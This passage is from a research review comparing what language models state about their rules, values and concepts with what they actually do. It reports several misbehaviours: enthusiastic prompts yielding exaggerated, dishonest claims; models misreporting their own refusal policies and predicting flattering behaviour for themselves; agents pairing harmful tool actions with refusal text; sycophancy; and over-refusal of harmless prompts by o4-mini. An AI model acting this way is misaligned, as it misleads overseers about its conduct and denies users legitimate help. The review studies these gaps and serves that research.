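3. Jones and colleagues replace that instruction with a bare request to edit, and compute the log-probability of the witty version after this neutral prompt.
4. They work out which small change to the model's internal numbers for the word "Edit" would raise that log-probability fastest.
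5. They repeat this for 100 questions and average the results.

The list of numbers from step 4 is a gradient:

$$v_w = \nabla_{h} \log P(o_w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the neutral prompt, $h$ is the list of numbers that represents "Edit" inside the model, and $o_w$ is the text the model wrote when asked for the style $w$. $P(o_w \mid x)$ is an ordinary string probability.

Two words have similar effects if their gradients point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. If each gradient had only two numbers, (3, 4) for "witty" and (4, 3) for "insulting", the cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96. Jones and colleagues tested two small open models, and counted words as similar above 0.93 for Mistral 7B Instruct and above 0.98 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They set these cut-offs as high as they could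 while keeping some pairs. The invented pair would count as similar for Mistral but not for Llama. Comparing all the words this way gives a thesaurus of the model's own usage.

A second thesaurus records what people expect. Ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered questions such as whether they would expect prose edited to be more professional to become more disrespectful. Three workers judged each pair of words, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. To save money, Jones and colleagues collected judgements on only 1,260 of the 27,084 possible pairs, those that the model's thesaurus had marked as clearly similar or clearly dissimilar. They also built a cheaper version in which GPT-4 predicted what people would expect.

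When a model treats two words as similar and people don't expect it to, asking for one may produce the other as a side effect. The model may also treat words as dissimilar when people expect them to go together, such as "thorough" and "detailed". Asking for a thorough text may then fail to make it more detailed.

### Witty and insulting, enthusiastic and dishonest

A mismatch between the thesauruses is only a prediction, so Jones and colleagues tested it on new tasks. In one, the model wrote 100 blog posts, memos, letters and similar pieces, once with the style word and once without it. GPT-4 then saw both versions of each piece in random order and judged, for example, which was more insulting. The table shows how many times out of 100 GPT-4 chose each version.

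| Word in the prompt | Model | Quality judged | Version with the word | Neutral version | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| witty | Mistral 7B | insulting | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| witty | Llama 3 8B | disrespectful | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| enthusiastic | Llama 3 8B | dishonest | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| enthusiastic | Llama 3 8B | obnoxious | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| playful | Llama 3 8B | hateful | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| empathetic | Llama 3 8B | insulting | 23 | 30 | 47 |

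In one enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope, Llama described water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars as a groundbreaking discovery and a possible sign of life, although astronomers had known about the vapour for decades.

The enthusiastic version was *more* dishonest in 97% of comparisons, which is a much weaker claim than that 97% of the articles were dishonest. The difference could be one inflated sentence each time. The prompts also told the model to make each text "maximally" enthusiastic, which invites exaggeration. A human copywriter given the same instruction might well exaggerate too, but Jones and colleagues didn't test human writers.

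The last two rows show that the model's thesaurus contains errors. It marked "empathetic" as similar to "insulting", but the empathetic texts were no more insulting than the neutral ones. On average, the side effects that TED predicted for Llama using the workers' expectations appeared in 79.7% of comparisons, compared with 48.1% for pairs that Jones and colleagues picked from the workers' expectations alone. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a moderate rate for a single pair means little. The second kind of mismatch was rarer and harder to predict. With the same model and workers, TED found three such pairs, which were confirmed in 28% of comparisons.

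GPT-4 seems to have been a reasonable judge. On 200 comparisons, it agreed with the majority view of three people 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the individuals themselves.

The human standard is more doubtful. The instructions told workers to label a change "unexpected" if it made the text worse, for example more insulting or hateful. A worker who expected a very humorous memo to offend somebody would still have had to label the offence unexpected. The workers' thesaurus therefore partly records what people don't want, and people may have expected some of its mismatches. The pairing of "enthusiastic" with "dishonest" doesn't have this problem because it came from GPT-4's version, whose prompt asked only what a smart person would expect.

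Training a model on answers edited to fit a principle could reinforce these side effects along with the principle. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model edits its own answers to fit written principles and then learns from the edits. Jones and colleagues took 27 of their phrases from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. When Mistral edited answers to support the "value of freedom", GPT-4 judged the result more manipulative in 85 of 100 comparisons.

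### Whether asking would have revealed the mismatch

Jones and colleagues never asked Llama or Mistral what "enthusiastic" meant to them, so the evidence is indirect. Llama wrote the definitions that the workers read, including those of "enthusiastic" and "obnoxious". Given those two definitions, all three workers still marked the change as unexpected, and Llama then produced it 99 times out of 100. But the instruction about worse texts would have led the workers to choose that label whatever the definitions were.

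GPT-4's answers are slightly better evidence. GPT-4 was asked whether a smart person making a text more enthusiastic would expect the text to become more dishonest by default, and the question was worded to encourage a "yes". It evidently answered no, since otherwise the pair would not have counted as a mismatch. But GPT-4 was a different model, and the question was about what a person would expect.

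Asking the model to define "enthusiastic" would therefore probably have missed the problem, because a normal definition doesn't mention honesty. A pointed question, such as "Are your enthusiastic articles less honest than your neutral ones?", might have got a "yes". But that answer could simply reflect what the model had read about hype, since Song and colleagues found no sign that models' answers draw on special access to their own probabilities. The evaluator would also have to think of asking about honesty. The 131 style words in this part of the study form about 17,000 ordered pairs, and the model's thesaurus is mainly useful for suggesting which pairs to check.

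A developer could apply the same idea to "do not give medical advice" by comparing the change the rule causes with the changes caused by "be brief", "sound unsure" and "add a disclaimer". If the rule's gradient nearly matched the one for "add a disclaimer", the rule might be doing little more than changing how replies end, and asking the model might not reveal this. But the gradient is an average over many prompts, so it can't show whether the heatwave question falls under the rule.

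### From a correct definition to a wrong example

People's expectations are the standard for judging how a model interprets style words. Mancoridis and colleagues chose concepts with a correct answer, so they can say that a model is wrong as well as surprising.

They start from how exams work for people. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function $f$ that gives 1 to every example the concept covers and 0 to everything else, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for every interpretation a person might hold,

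$$f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ f = f^*$$

A person who correctly answers the questions used to test a concept understands it. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that pattern when asked to define it, so the definition exposes the error. A model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and could then answer the same questions correctly but still apply the concept wrongly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

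Their opening illustration shows the pattern in GPT-4o:

1. Asked what an ABAB rhyming scheme is, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth.
2. It then had to complete a four-line poem in that scheme. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". The third was "Lies a lonely cat, sitting" followed by a blank. "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o wrote "soft".
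3. Asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that it doesn't.

"Soft" shares its vowel with "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong lines.

In the full experiment, seven models each defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B. Mancoridis and colleagues marked the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct. Wherever the definition was correct, they tested the model on three uses of the concept:

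- For classification, the model judged whether an example was a true instance. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and 40 Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for biases.
- For generation, it produced an instance under extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- For editing, it changed an example so that the concept applied or no longer applied, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

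The main failure rates are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. A model that guesses gets half the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that models got 27.5% of the questions wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, because guessing is very unlikely to produce, for example, a valid haiku, so 0.40 means 40% wrong.

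*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the results. The doubling does make 0.55 look like failure on most questions, but the critique wrongly halves the rates for all three tasks. Gemini's rate for generating game theory examples is 1.00, based on one response for each of nine concepts. This rate can't have been doubled, because Gemini would then have got four and a half responses wrong.

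All seven models had this gap. Before doubling, classification error rates ranged from 23.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33% for Qwen2-VL. Error rates in generation ranged from 23% for Claude to 62% for Qwen2-VL, and in editing from 29% for Claude to 52% for Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-R1. The generation figures are rough because each model wrote only one response per concept.

### Why the grammar results point the other way

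Here the models defined the concepts correctly but then got the examples wrong, so relying on their definitions would have overstated what they could do with the concepts. In the grammar experiments, asking models had instead understated what they encoded, because they preferred the right sentence but then answered the question about it wrongly.

The results are compatible because the questions test different things. The web has many definitions of a haiku, and a model can repeat one without counting syllables. Its training data probably doesn't include the particular sentence in a grammar test labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, so the model has to work out the answer.

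The classification task is also a metalinguistic prompt. When a model defines slant rhyme correctly and then misjudges whether two words are an example, both outputs are stated interpretations, not behaviour. The gap between 94.2% correct definitions and 72.5% correct verdicts is therefore a gap between answers to two kinds of question. From a model's correct definition of medical advice, the developer with a rule about it can infer fairly little about how the same model would classify the heatwave question, and even less about how it would reply.

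Asking a model to classify cases is a better test, though still imperfect. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated an exam that requires a correct definition plus some correct classifications, and checked how often a model that passed would then answer ten more questions correctly. A model that only had to give the definition did so 19% of the time, and one that also had to get four classifications right did so 40% of the time. The chance doubled, though they call the gain modest. The standard is strict, presumably requiring all ten answers to be right. A model with an independent 85% chance on each question would meet it only about 20% of the time.

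### Poor skill or a different concept

One objection is that the models understood the concepts but lacked the skill to carry out the tasks. The task demands described by Hu and Frank would be one cause of such failures. The LessWrong critique adds that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with selected examples and did not test people on the tasks.

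Their results by domain support the objection considerably. The table shows the average share of wrong answers across the seven models, again with the doubling undone.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models were best at recognising examples from game theory but worst at producing them, and the reverse was true for psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged only 9% of the game theory examples but failed 63% of the time when it had to construct one. Faulty concepts don't explain this pattern, because the models should then have done badly on every task in the domain they understood worst.

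The tasks themselves explain much of this. In game theory, a model might have to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A model can know what Pareto optimal means and still fail to construct such a table. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 scored edits, so it largely determines the overall editing rate. For psychological biases, the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post, so some of the models' errors may be on cases where the psychologists disagreed.

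Mancoridis and colleagues ran a further test that bears on the objection. They asked nine models, including two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, to produce true and false examples of each concept, and then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether each example was a true instance. A model with an odd but consistent concept should stand by its own examples. Overall, models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and under 2% for o3-mini. (The published scores are twice as high, because guessing again counts as 1.)

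This is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't consistently applying a private concept, but it doesn't rule out poor skill. A model also contradicts itself if it writes a bad slant rhyme by accident and then correctly rejects it, or writes a good one and misjudges it. In the ABAB example, GPT-4o's last answer suggests that it had the concept but made a mistake in writing the poem. Mancoridis and colleagues interpret contradictions as conflicting notions of the same idea, which is possible, but their test can't distinguish this from mistakes in writing or checking.

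Their other automated test has a similar weakness. A model answered a question from a standard exam set, wrote related questions, answered those, and then graded its own answers. It also graded versions into which it had put a subtle error. Its grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the 31% a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But if a supposed error isn't one, a model that correctly approves the answer still counts as failing, so the true rate could also be lower.

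The classification errors are the hardest to attribute to a lack of skill, because the model only has to answer yes or no. Even these may partly reflect a bias towards one answer, or difficulty with a step such as counting syllables, which is hard for a model that processes text as tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a correct definition is poor evidence of correct use, but it doesn't settle whether the models had the wrong concept.

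A developer would want to know whether a model has the wrong concept or fails to apply the right one, because the remedies differ. If it misapplies "medical advice" because its concept is too broad, a more precise definition in the system prompt may help. If it already has the right concept but fails to apply it, another definition will probably change nothing, and worked examples or time to reason may do more.

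Searches found no replication on models from 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown. Leading models can very likely find a rhyme for "out" by now. As the LessWrong critique points out, reasoning models contradicted themselves less in the original data. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did so 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But R1 was no better than V3 at generating examples (39% wrong, compared with 38%) and worse at editing them (52% wrong, compared with 36%).

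## Rules and values a model states, compared with what it does

A chatbot's refusal rules may not be written down anywhere, because they come largely from training. A researcher can still ask the chatbot for its rules, then send it requests and check whether its responses match the stated rules.

### Asking for the rule first

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, did this with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies. For each of 45 categories of harm, the model had to state its default behaviour, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and finally its policy in one sentence. The prompt warned that its real responses would be tested against these answers. A judge model then sorted each stated rule into one of four types:

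- An absolute rule refuses every request in the category.
- A conditional rule refuses unless some condition holds, such as an educational purpose.
- An adaptive rule has conditions too, but also depends on framing, for instance whether the request is presented as fiction.
- An opaque rule is too vague to test, or the model declined to state it.

In separate conversations, each model received 11,874 test prompts, for a total of 47,496 responses. Most prompts came from SORRY-Bench, which has 450 requests meant to be clearly harmful, ten per category, and 9,000 rewordings of them in slang, dialect, misspelt English and other languages. The rest came from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones, and from OR-Bench, whose requests only sound dangerous.

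The consistency score for model $m$ and category $c$ is the share of predictions that came true:

$$\text{SNCS}(m,c) = \frac{\text{prompts where the reply matches the rule's prediction}}{\text{prompts for which the rule makes a prediction}}$$

A model's overall score is the average over its categories, leaving out the opaque ones. The table also gives the refusal rates on SORRY-Bench.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Consistency score | Refused, original prompts | Refused, reworded prompts |
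|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

For 13 categories (29%), o4-mini stated no testable rule. Asked about hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that. All four models stated the same type of rule in five categories (11%). Given the totals in the table, chance alone would produce two or three such matches. Mittal concludes that safety training doesn't lead models to a shared policy, and that the reasoning model follows its rules more consistently but can state fewer of them.

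### A score that mostly counts refusals

All three testable types of rule predict that the model will refuse every SORRY-Bench prompt because, Mittal reasons, the prompts contain none of the conditions or framings that would permit an answer. A refusal therefore counts as consistent and an answer as a violation, whichever rule the model stated. In one worked example, GPT-4.1 stated that it refuses all requests for help with threats, then refused 72 of 207 prompts. Its score was its refusal rate, 0.348, and would have been the same if it had stated a conditional rule.

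There is also no type for a rule of answering by default, although the first question offers that option. This matters most in the lowest-scoring category, religious proselytising, where a typical prompt is a request for a social media post praising Hinduism or Buddhism. DeepSeek stated that it always refuses such requests and then wrote the post, so its stated rule was wrong. But a model that said it would write such posts, and then did, would not have fitted any type.

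The refusal rates don't fully explain why GPT-4.1 scored so far above DeepSeek and Llama. The likely reason is that Mittal scored adaptive rules on only the ten original prompts per category, but scored the other types on the rewordings as well. The two adaptive categories with published counts each have ten prompts. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.636 on its 32 adaptive categories, which at ten prompts each would make about 116 violations. This is close to the reported 6% of its 1,879 violations across all rule types, or about 113. At 200 prompts per category, it would have had more than 2,300 adaptive violations, which is above that total.

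Models are much more likely to refuse the original prompts, so a model with many adaptive rules had an easier test. GPT-4.1 loses most of its lead on absolute rules, where the models faced the same kind of test. It scored 0.324 on these, compared with 0.264 for DeepSeek and 0.214 for Llama.

o4-mini's high score survives this correction, but it seems to come from refusing nearly everything. It refused 76% of the XSTest prompts and 100% of the OR-Bench ones, which are harmless. Some of those refusals weren't even its own. Mittal ran the models through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocks some requests before the model can reply, and counted each block as a refusal.

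The scoring could also have counted some refusals as compliance. It first checked replies against a list of 48 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counted a substantial reply containing none of them as compliance. If the list is entirely in English, as the published examples are, a long refusal in Chinese would count as compliance. The steep fall in refusals on reworded prompts may therefore be partly an artefact of the scoring.

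### The judge, the safe prompts and the category names

Mittal describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four models under evaluation, but it is one of the four. This probably did little harm to the classification of rule types, since GPT-4o classified the same 180 statements and agreed on 86.7% of them, including 43 of DeepSeek's own 45. Most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini, where GPT-4o classified 13 rules as opaque that DeepSeek had classified as absolute. By GPT-4o's classification, o4-mini stated no testable rule for 58% of categories, twice the published share. DeepSeek also judged whether ambiguous replies, including its own, were refusals, and GPT-4o did not check those judgements.

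The results on safe prompts are harder to explain. Under Mittal's scoring, a model that states an absolute rule breaks it by answering even a safe XSTest request. DeepSeek and Llama stated absolute rules for at least three quarters of the categories and refused fewer than 40% of the XSTest prompts, so XSTest should have produced many violations. But all 14,072 violations Mittal reports came from SORRY-Bench. Mittal takes the absence of violations on XSTest as evidence that the SORRY-Bench violations are genuine.

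A more likely explanation is that the score included almost no safe prompts. In the example about threats, ten original prompts and 200 rewordings would already make 210, more than the 207 that Mittal scored. Without safe prompts, the audit can't detect a model that refuses too much. It also can't test the exceptions in a conditional rule, because that takes requests to which the exceptions apply.

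The models were given only the names of the categories, so they also had to interpret them. In the category "Crime instructions (burglary)", one prompt counted against GPT-4.1 asks how to lay claim to part of a neighbour's land. A model could refuse every request about burglary and still answer that one, because it isn't about burglary. Prompts about fishing and hunting appear under a heading about poisoning animals. Mittal inspected the five lowest-scoring categories and found that the labels fitted, but in others the apparent gap between rule and behaviour may be a disagreement about what a term covers.

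A rougher comparison avoids most of these problems. If DeepSeek had kept its absolute rules, it would have refused at least 76% of the original prompts, since the rules covered that share of the categories. It refused 66%. Llama's rules required it to refuse at least 80%, and it refused 56%. So both models overstated how much they refuse, even with the prompts in their plainest wording. The comparison shows no such overstatement for GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, which refused far more than their absolute rules required.

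### Deeds that are also answers

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares statements with choices across a wider range of subjects. Its Words and Deeds Consistency Test has 1,225 pairs of questions. In one pair, the "word" question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. In the "deed" question, the model plays a summer camp counsellor choosing between a competitive obstacle course and team-building challenges. The options correspond, so a model that answers "cooperate" and then picks the obstacle course is inconsistent.

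Of the pairs, 509 cover opinions, 115 cover non-ethical values (such as making one's parents proud), 500 cover ethical values and 101 cover economic theory. For the first three domains, GPT-4 wrote the deed questions by choosing an occupation, a situation and one action for each stance. Two graduate students checked the deed questions and rewrote about 15%.

The test compares a model's answers to general questions with its answers to particular ones, so its name overstates what it measures. The "deeds" are also multiple-choice answers, because the prompt in both halves tells the model to answer with a single letter and no explanation. In the theory domain, they are answers to textbook exercises, such as working out how much a car adds to GDP. Comparing general and particular answers is still relevant to a rule, because a model might say in general that sleep tips aren't medical advice and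 then pick "refuse" when a scenario involves an insomniac.

The consistency score is the share of pairs in which both answers express the same stance. Random guessing would give 0.50. The last column is a second score based on answer probabilities.

| Model | Average | Ethical values | Opinions | Theory | Other values | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.67 | – |
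| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B, before tuning | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, before tuning | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Ten of the 12 models tested were inconsistent on more than 30% of pairs. *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, a larger test from the same year, used a set of 14,800 actions spanning 12 cultures and also found substantial mismatches between the values models stated and the actions they chose.

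However, a model can score high even if its words don't predict its deeds. If a model picked the ethical option in 91% of word questions and 91% of deed questions, with no connection between the two, its answers would still match in about 84% of pairs, which is GPT-4 Turbo's score for ethical values. Someone who ignored the model's words and always predicted the ethical action would be right 91% of the time.

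The probability score runs from 0 to 1 and compares how the model divides its probability between the two options in each half of a pair:

$$\text{PCS} = 1 - \text{JSD}(P_{\text{word}}, P_{\text{deed}})$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A model that gives cooperation a probability of 0.52 in the word question and 0.48 in the deed question has changed its answer, but its probability score is 0.999. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the score falls to 0.29. Untuned models have hardly any preference, so a tiny shift in probability reverses their answer. This explains why they score about 0.96 while contradicting themselves on a third of pairs or more.

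Xu and colleagues conclude from a fall in the probability score that tuning makes inconsistency worse. But the share of consistent answers rose in three of the five model families they tested before and after tuning. Tuned models are more confident, and the score penalises contradictions much more heavily when the model is confident. The fall may therefore reflect only greater confidence when tuned models contradict themselves.

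### Training the words without the deeds

If one underlying belief produced both kinds of answer, training a model to change one should change the other. Xu and colleagues tested this with the questions about opinions and non-ethical values, which have no correct answer. They trained small models, mainly with 6 or 7 billion parameters, to reverse their original answers to the word questions only, then checked whether the answers to the deed questions also changed. They also trained models on the deed questions and checked the word questions.

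The trained answers changed far more often than the untrained ones. When untrained answers changed, a substantial portion moved away from the trained stance. Changes the model learned early in each phase of training carried over better than later ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the knowledge behind words and the knowledge behind deeds aren't stored in a single space.

That claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Training a small model to write "B" after a particular question may teach it little more than to write "B" there, in which case no belief has changed that could affect what it does. Broader training improved consistency, which reached 0.86 for Mistral 7B Instruct when automatically generated matching questions were added to the data, compared with 0.71 when each question was just repeated. Asking models to explain the guiding belief before choosing did much less. It raised GPT-4's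 consistency from 0.76 to 0.79 and slightly lowered that of two of the smaller models.

A developer who trains a model to say "I never give medical advice" may not change its replies about drug doses. Training the model on those replies may also fail to correct what it says about itself.

### When the model can actually do something

*Lumen-bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring real actions because its models can call software tools. In 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call, a judge model found that 8.57% combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection in the text. For Llama 4 Scout the share was 50%, although it made only 272 such calls. These figures rely on the judge's labels and may be rough, but they matter to anyone who audits an agent by reading its replies, because those cases would look like refusals.

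*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how committed they were to a policy, then put them under pressure to break it. The agents professed strong or absolute commitment in every run. Under pressure, Gemma kept to the policy 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Because the agents always professed commitment, the gap between their statements and their behaviour is the failure rate, much as Mittal's score is largely a refusal rate. The statements predicted behaviour correctly most of the time, but they didn't show which agent would break the policy or when.

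### Stated rules against usual behaviour

A stated rule is useful as a forecast only if it predicts the model's behaviour more accurately than an evaluator could without it. The simplest baseline is to predict that the model will do what it usually does. On the reworded prompts in Mittal's audit, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Llama usually answered. Predicting an answer every time would have been right in 77%, 86% and 81% of cases, while the forecast of refusal that Mittal derived from the rules would have been right in 23%, 14% and 19%. On the original prompts, all four models usually refused, so the two forecasts are the same.

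This comparison puts the stated rules at a slight disadvantage, since the baseline needs observed behaviour and an evaluator may not have any. It also shows that the audit is badly suited to the question, because a forecast that is the same for every prompt can't be more accurate than always predicting the model's usual behaviour, however accurately the model describes itself.

*Looking Inward* (2024) directly compared what models say they do with what they do, by asking them to predict properties of their own replies. Without special training, only GPT-4o beat a baseline that always guesses the model's most common behaviour, and only slightly.

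Models do much better when they are shown the actual request and asked whether they would refuse it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict this for 300 requests, each in three wordings, and then sent the same requests in fresh conversations. The predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. The published error figures imply that always predicting a model's more common behaviour would have been right only about 75% of the time for the two Claude models and 60% for GPT-5.2.

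For Sonnet 4, at least, a slightly better baseline is about as accurate as the model's own predictions. Gondil had graded the requests by harm in five levels. Judging from the figures, Sonnet 4 refused all the "clearly harmful" requests, 57% of the "likely harmful" ones and almost none of the rest. Predicting refusal for the top two levels and an answer for the others would then be right about 93% of the time, as Sonnet 4's own predictions were. On the "likely harmful" requests, the model's predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the baseline, but it lost that advantage by predicting refusals of "borderline" requests that it went on to answer.

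Self-prediction was weakest where a model's behaviour varied with the wording. If a model refuses one or two of the three wordings, guessing its majority response is right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2's own predictions were right on 66% to 69% of such cases, and the Claude models' on 75% to 79%. The heatwave question, with its refusal rate of 30%, is this sort of case. (Gondil remarks that hardly any requests had refusal rates near 50%, but three wordings can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.)

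An accurate prediction may not reflect knowledge that the model has about itself, as the introspection experiments showed for grammar. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this for behaviour, using nine evaluations of traits such as sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model drops a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushes back, and asked the model to predict those rates. They then correlated different forecasts with the measured rates and averaged the correlations over the evaluations and 12 model configurations.

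| Forecast | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

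The last forecast did best, even though it was made without querying the model under test. Asking a model about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking it about itself, and the answers were less flattering. For harmful behaviours, the rates that models predicted for themselves from a description were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rates they predicted for a generic agent. Frontier models did not describe themselves significantly more accurately than smaller models did.

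The two sets of results fit together if models know fairly well what makes a chatbot refuse. That knowledge is enough to sort Gondil's requests, most of which are obviously safe or obviously harmful. It doesn't help much with predicting how one model differs from another, which a developer choosing a model would want to know. The average of other models doesn't solve this problem. On one test of whether agents follow a policy, where models differed widely, the average's correlation was −0.09, though the correlation for self-prediction with the exact questions was only 0.11. Across all nine evaluations, self-predictions made with the exact questions did add a little to what the average could predict.

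Asking a model about itself can also change the behaviour its answer is meant to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models behaved differently after any self-report, even one on an unrelated topic. Mittal and Gondil both avoided this by testing behaviour in a fresh conversation.

A model's general statement that it never gives medical advice is therefore a poor guide to its replies. Much of the statement is a guess about chatbots in general, and it probably leans towards what sounds responsible. If the developer can run the model, sampling its replies is better. A sample of twenty replies to the heatwave question would have about a 95% chance of consisting mostly of answers, and predicting an answer would then be right for 70% of users. If sampling isn't possible, showing the model the actual question and asking how a typical AI assistant would respond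 is better than asking the model for its rule.

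## Published behaviour specifications

If a developer has published a model's rules, an evaluator can read them instead of asking the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, which is revised often, covers safety limits, such as not producing extremist content, and matters of style, such as the usual length of a refusal. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of short principles, many of which a model used to choose between two replies during training. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document, mostly in prose, that gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants.

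Researchers can use a published behaviour specification in two ways. They can show a model a rule and a finished reply and ask whether the reply complies, in which case the model's verdict is a stated interpretation of the rule. Or they can send the model a request to which the rule applies and have someone else score its reply, which is a behavioural measure. If a model interpreted "medical advice" the same way when judging replies as when writing them, its verdicts would be an easy way to estimate what it treats as medical advice when a user asks for help.

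### Five judges and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 56 principles from the 2023 constitution as rules that begin "Your response must". Five open models (two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B) then gave verdicts on whether the replies in real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, complied with each rule.

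For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment. A rule about respecting freedom of thought and religion was among the least disputed, with disagreement in 21% of conversations.

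He and colleagues measured the size of each split by its entropy. If a share $p$ of the judges say that a reply complies, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. The equality rule averaged 0.81, which implies that the judges split three to two in about half of conversations.

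Most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality. A reply that fixes a spreadsheet formula doesn't recognise a right to anything, so one judge might call it a violation while another reasons that it does nothing wrong. A second experiment supports this explanation. He and colleagues had a model reword some of the rules, then tested the new versions on a single judge that they told to read each rule in 12 different ways. When "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became "must not promote or condone" them, average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Only the new wording settles whether a reply that never mentions torture complies.

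Rewording a rule until judges agree on how to apply it can also remove its original meaning. He and colleagues tried several methods, one of which turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a rule that every response must include a safety-promoting "song or rhyme", which judges can easily agree is present or absent.

### Medical advice, read narrowly and broadly

Two of the 12 ways of reading correspond to rival schools of legal interpretation. The narrow instruction is for the judge to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. The broad instruction is to work out what a reasonable designer of the rule wanted to achieve, even if the answer departs from the text.

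One of the 56 rules says that a response "must not imply medical authority or expertise nor offer specific medical advice", and adds that general medical discussion is acceptable. Suppose the user who asks about drinking water in a heatwave mentions that he has heart failure. The two readings could plausibly give these verdicts:

| Reply | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Most adults do well on two to three litres a day in hot weather." | Complies, because it is a general statement about adults | Violates the rule, because this user may act on it and exceed his fluid limit |
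| "With heart failure, you should keep to the fluid limit your doctor set." | Violates the rule, because it tells a particular patient what to do | Complies, because it sends him back to his doctor's instructions |

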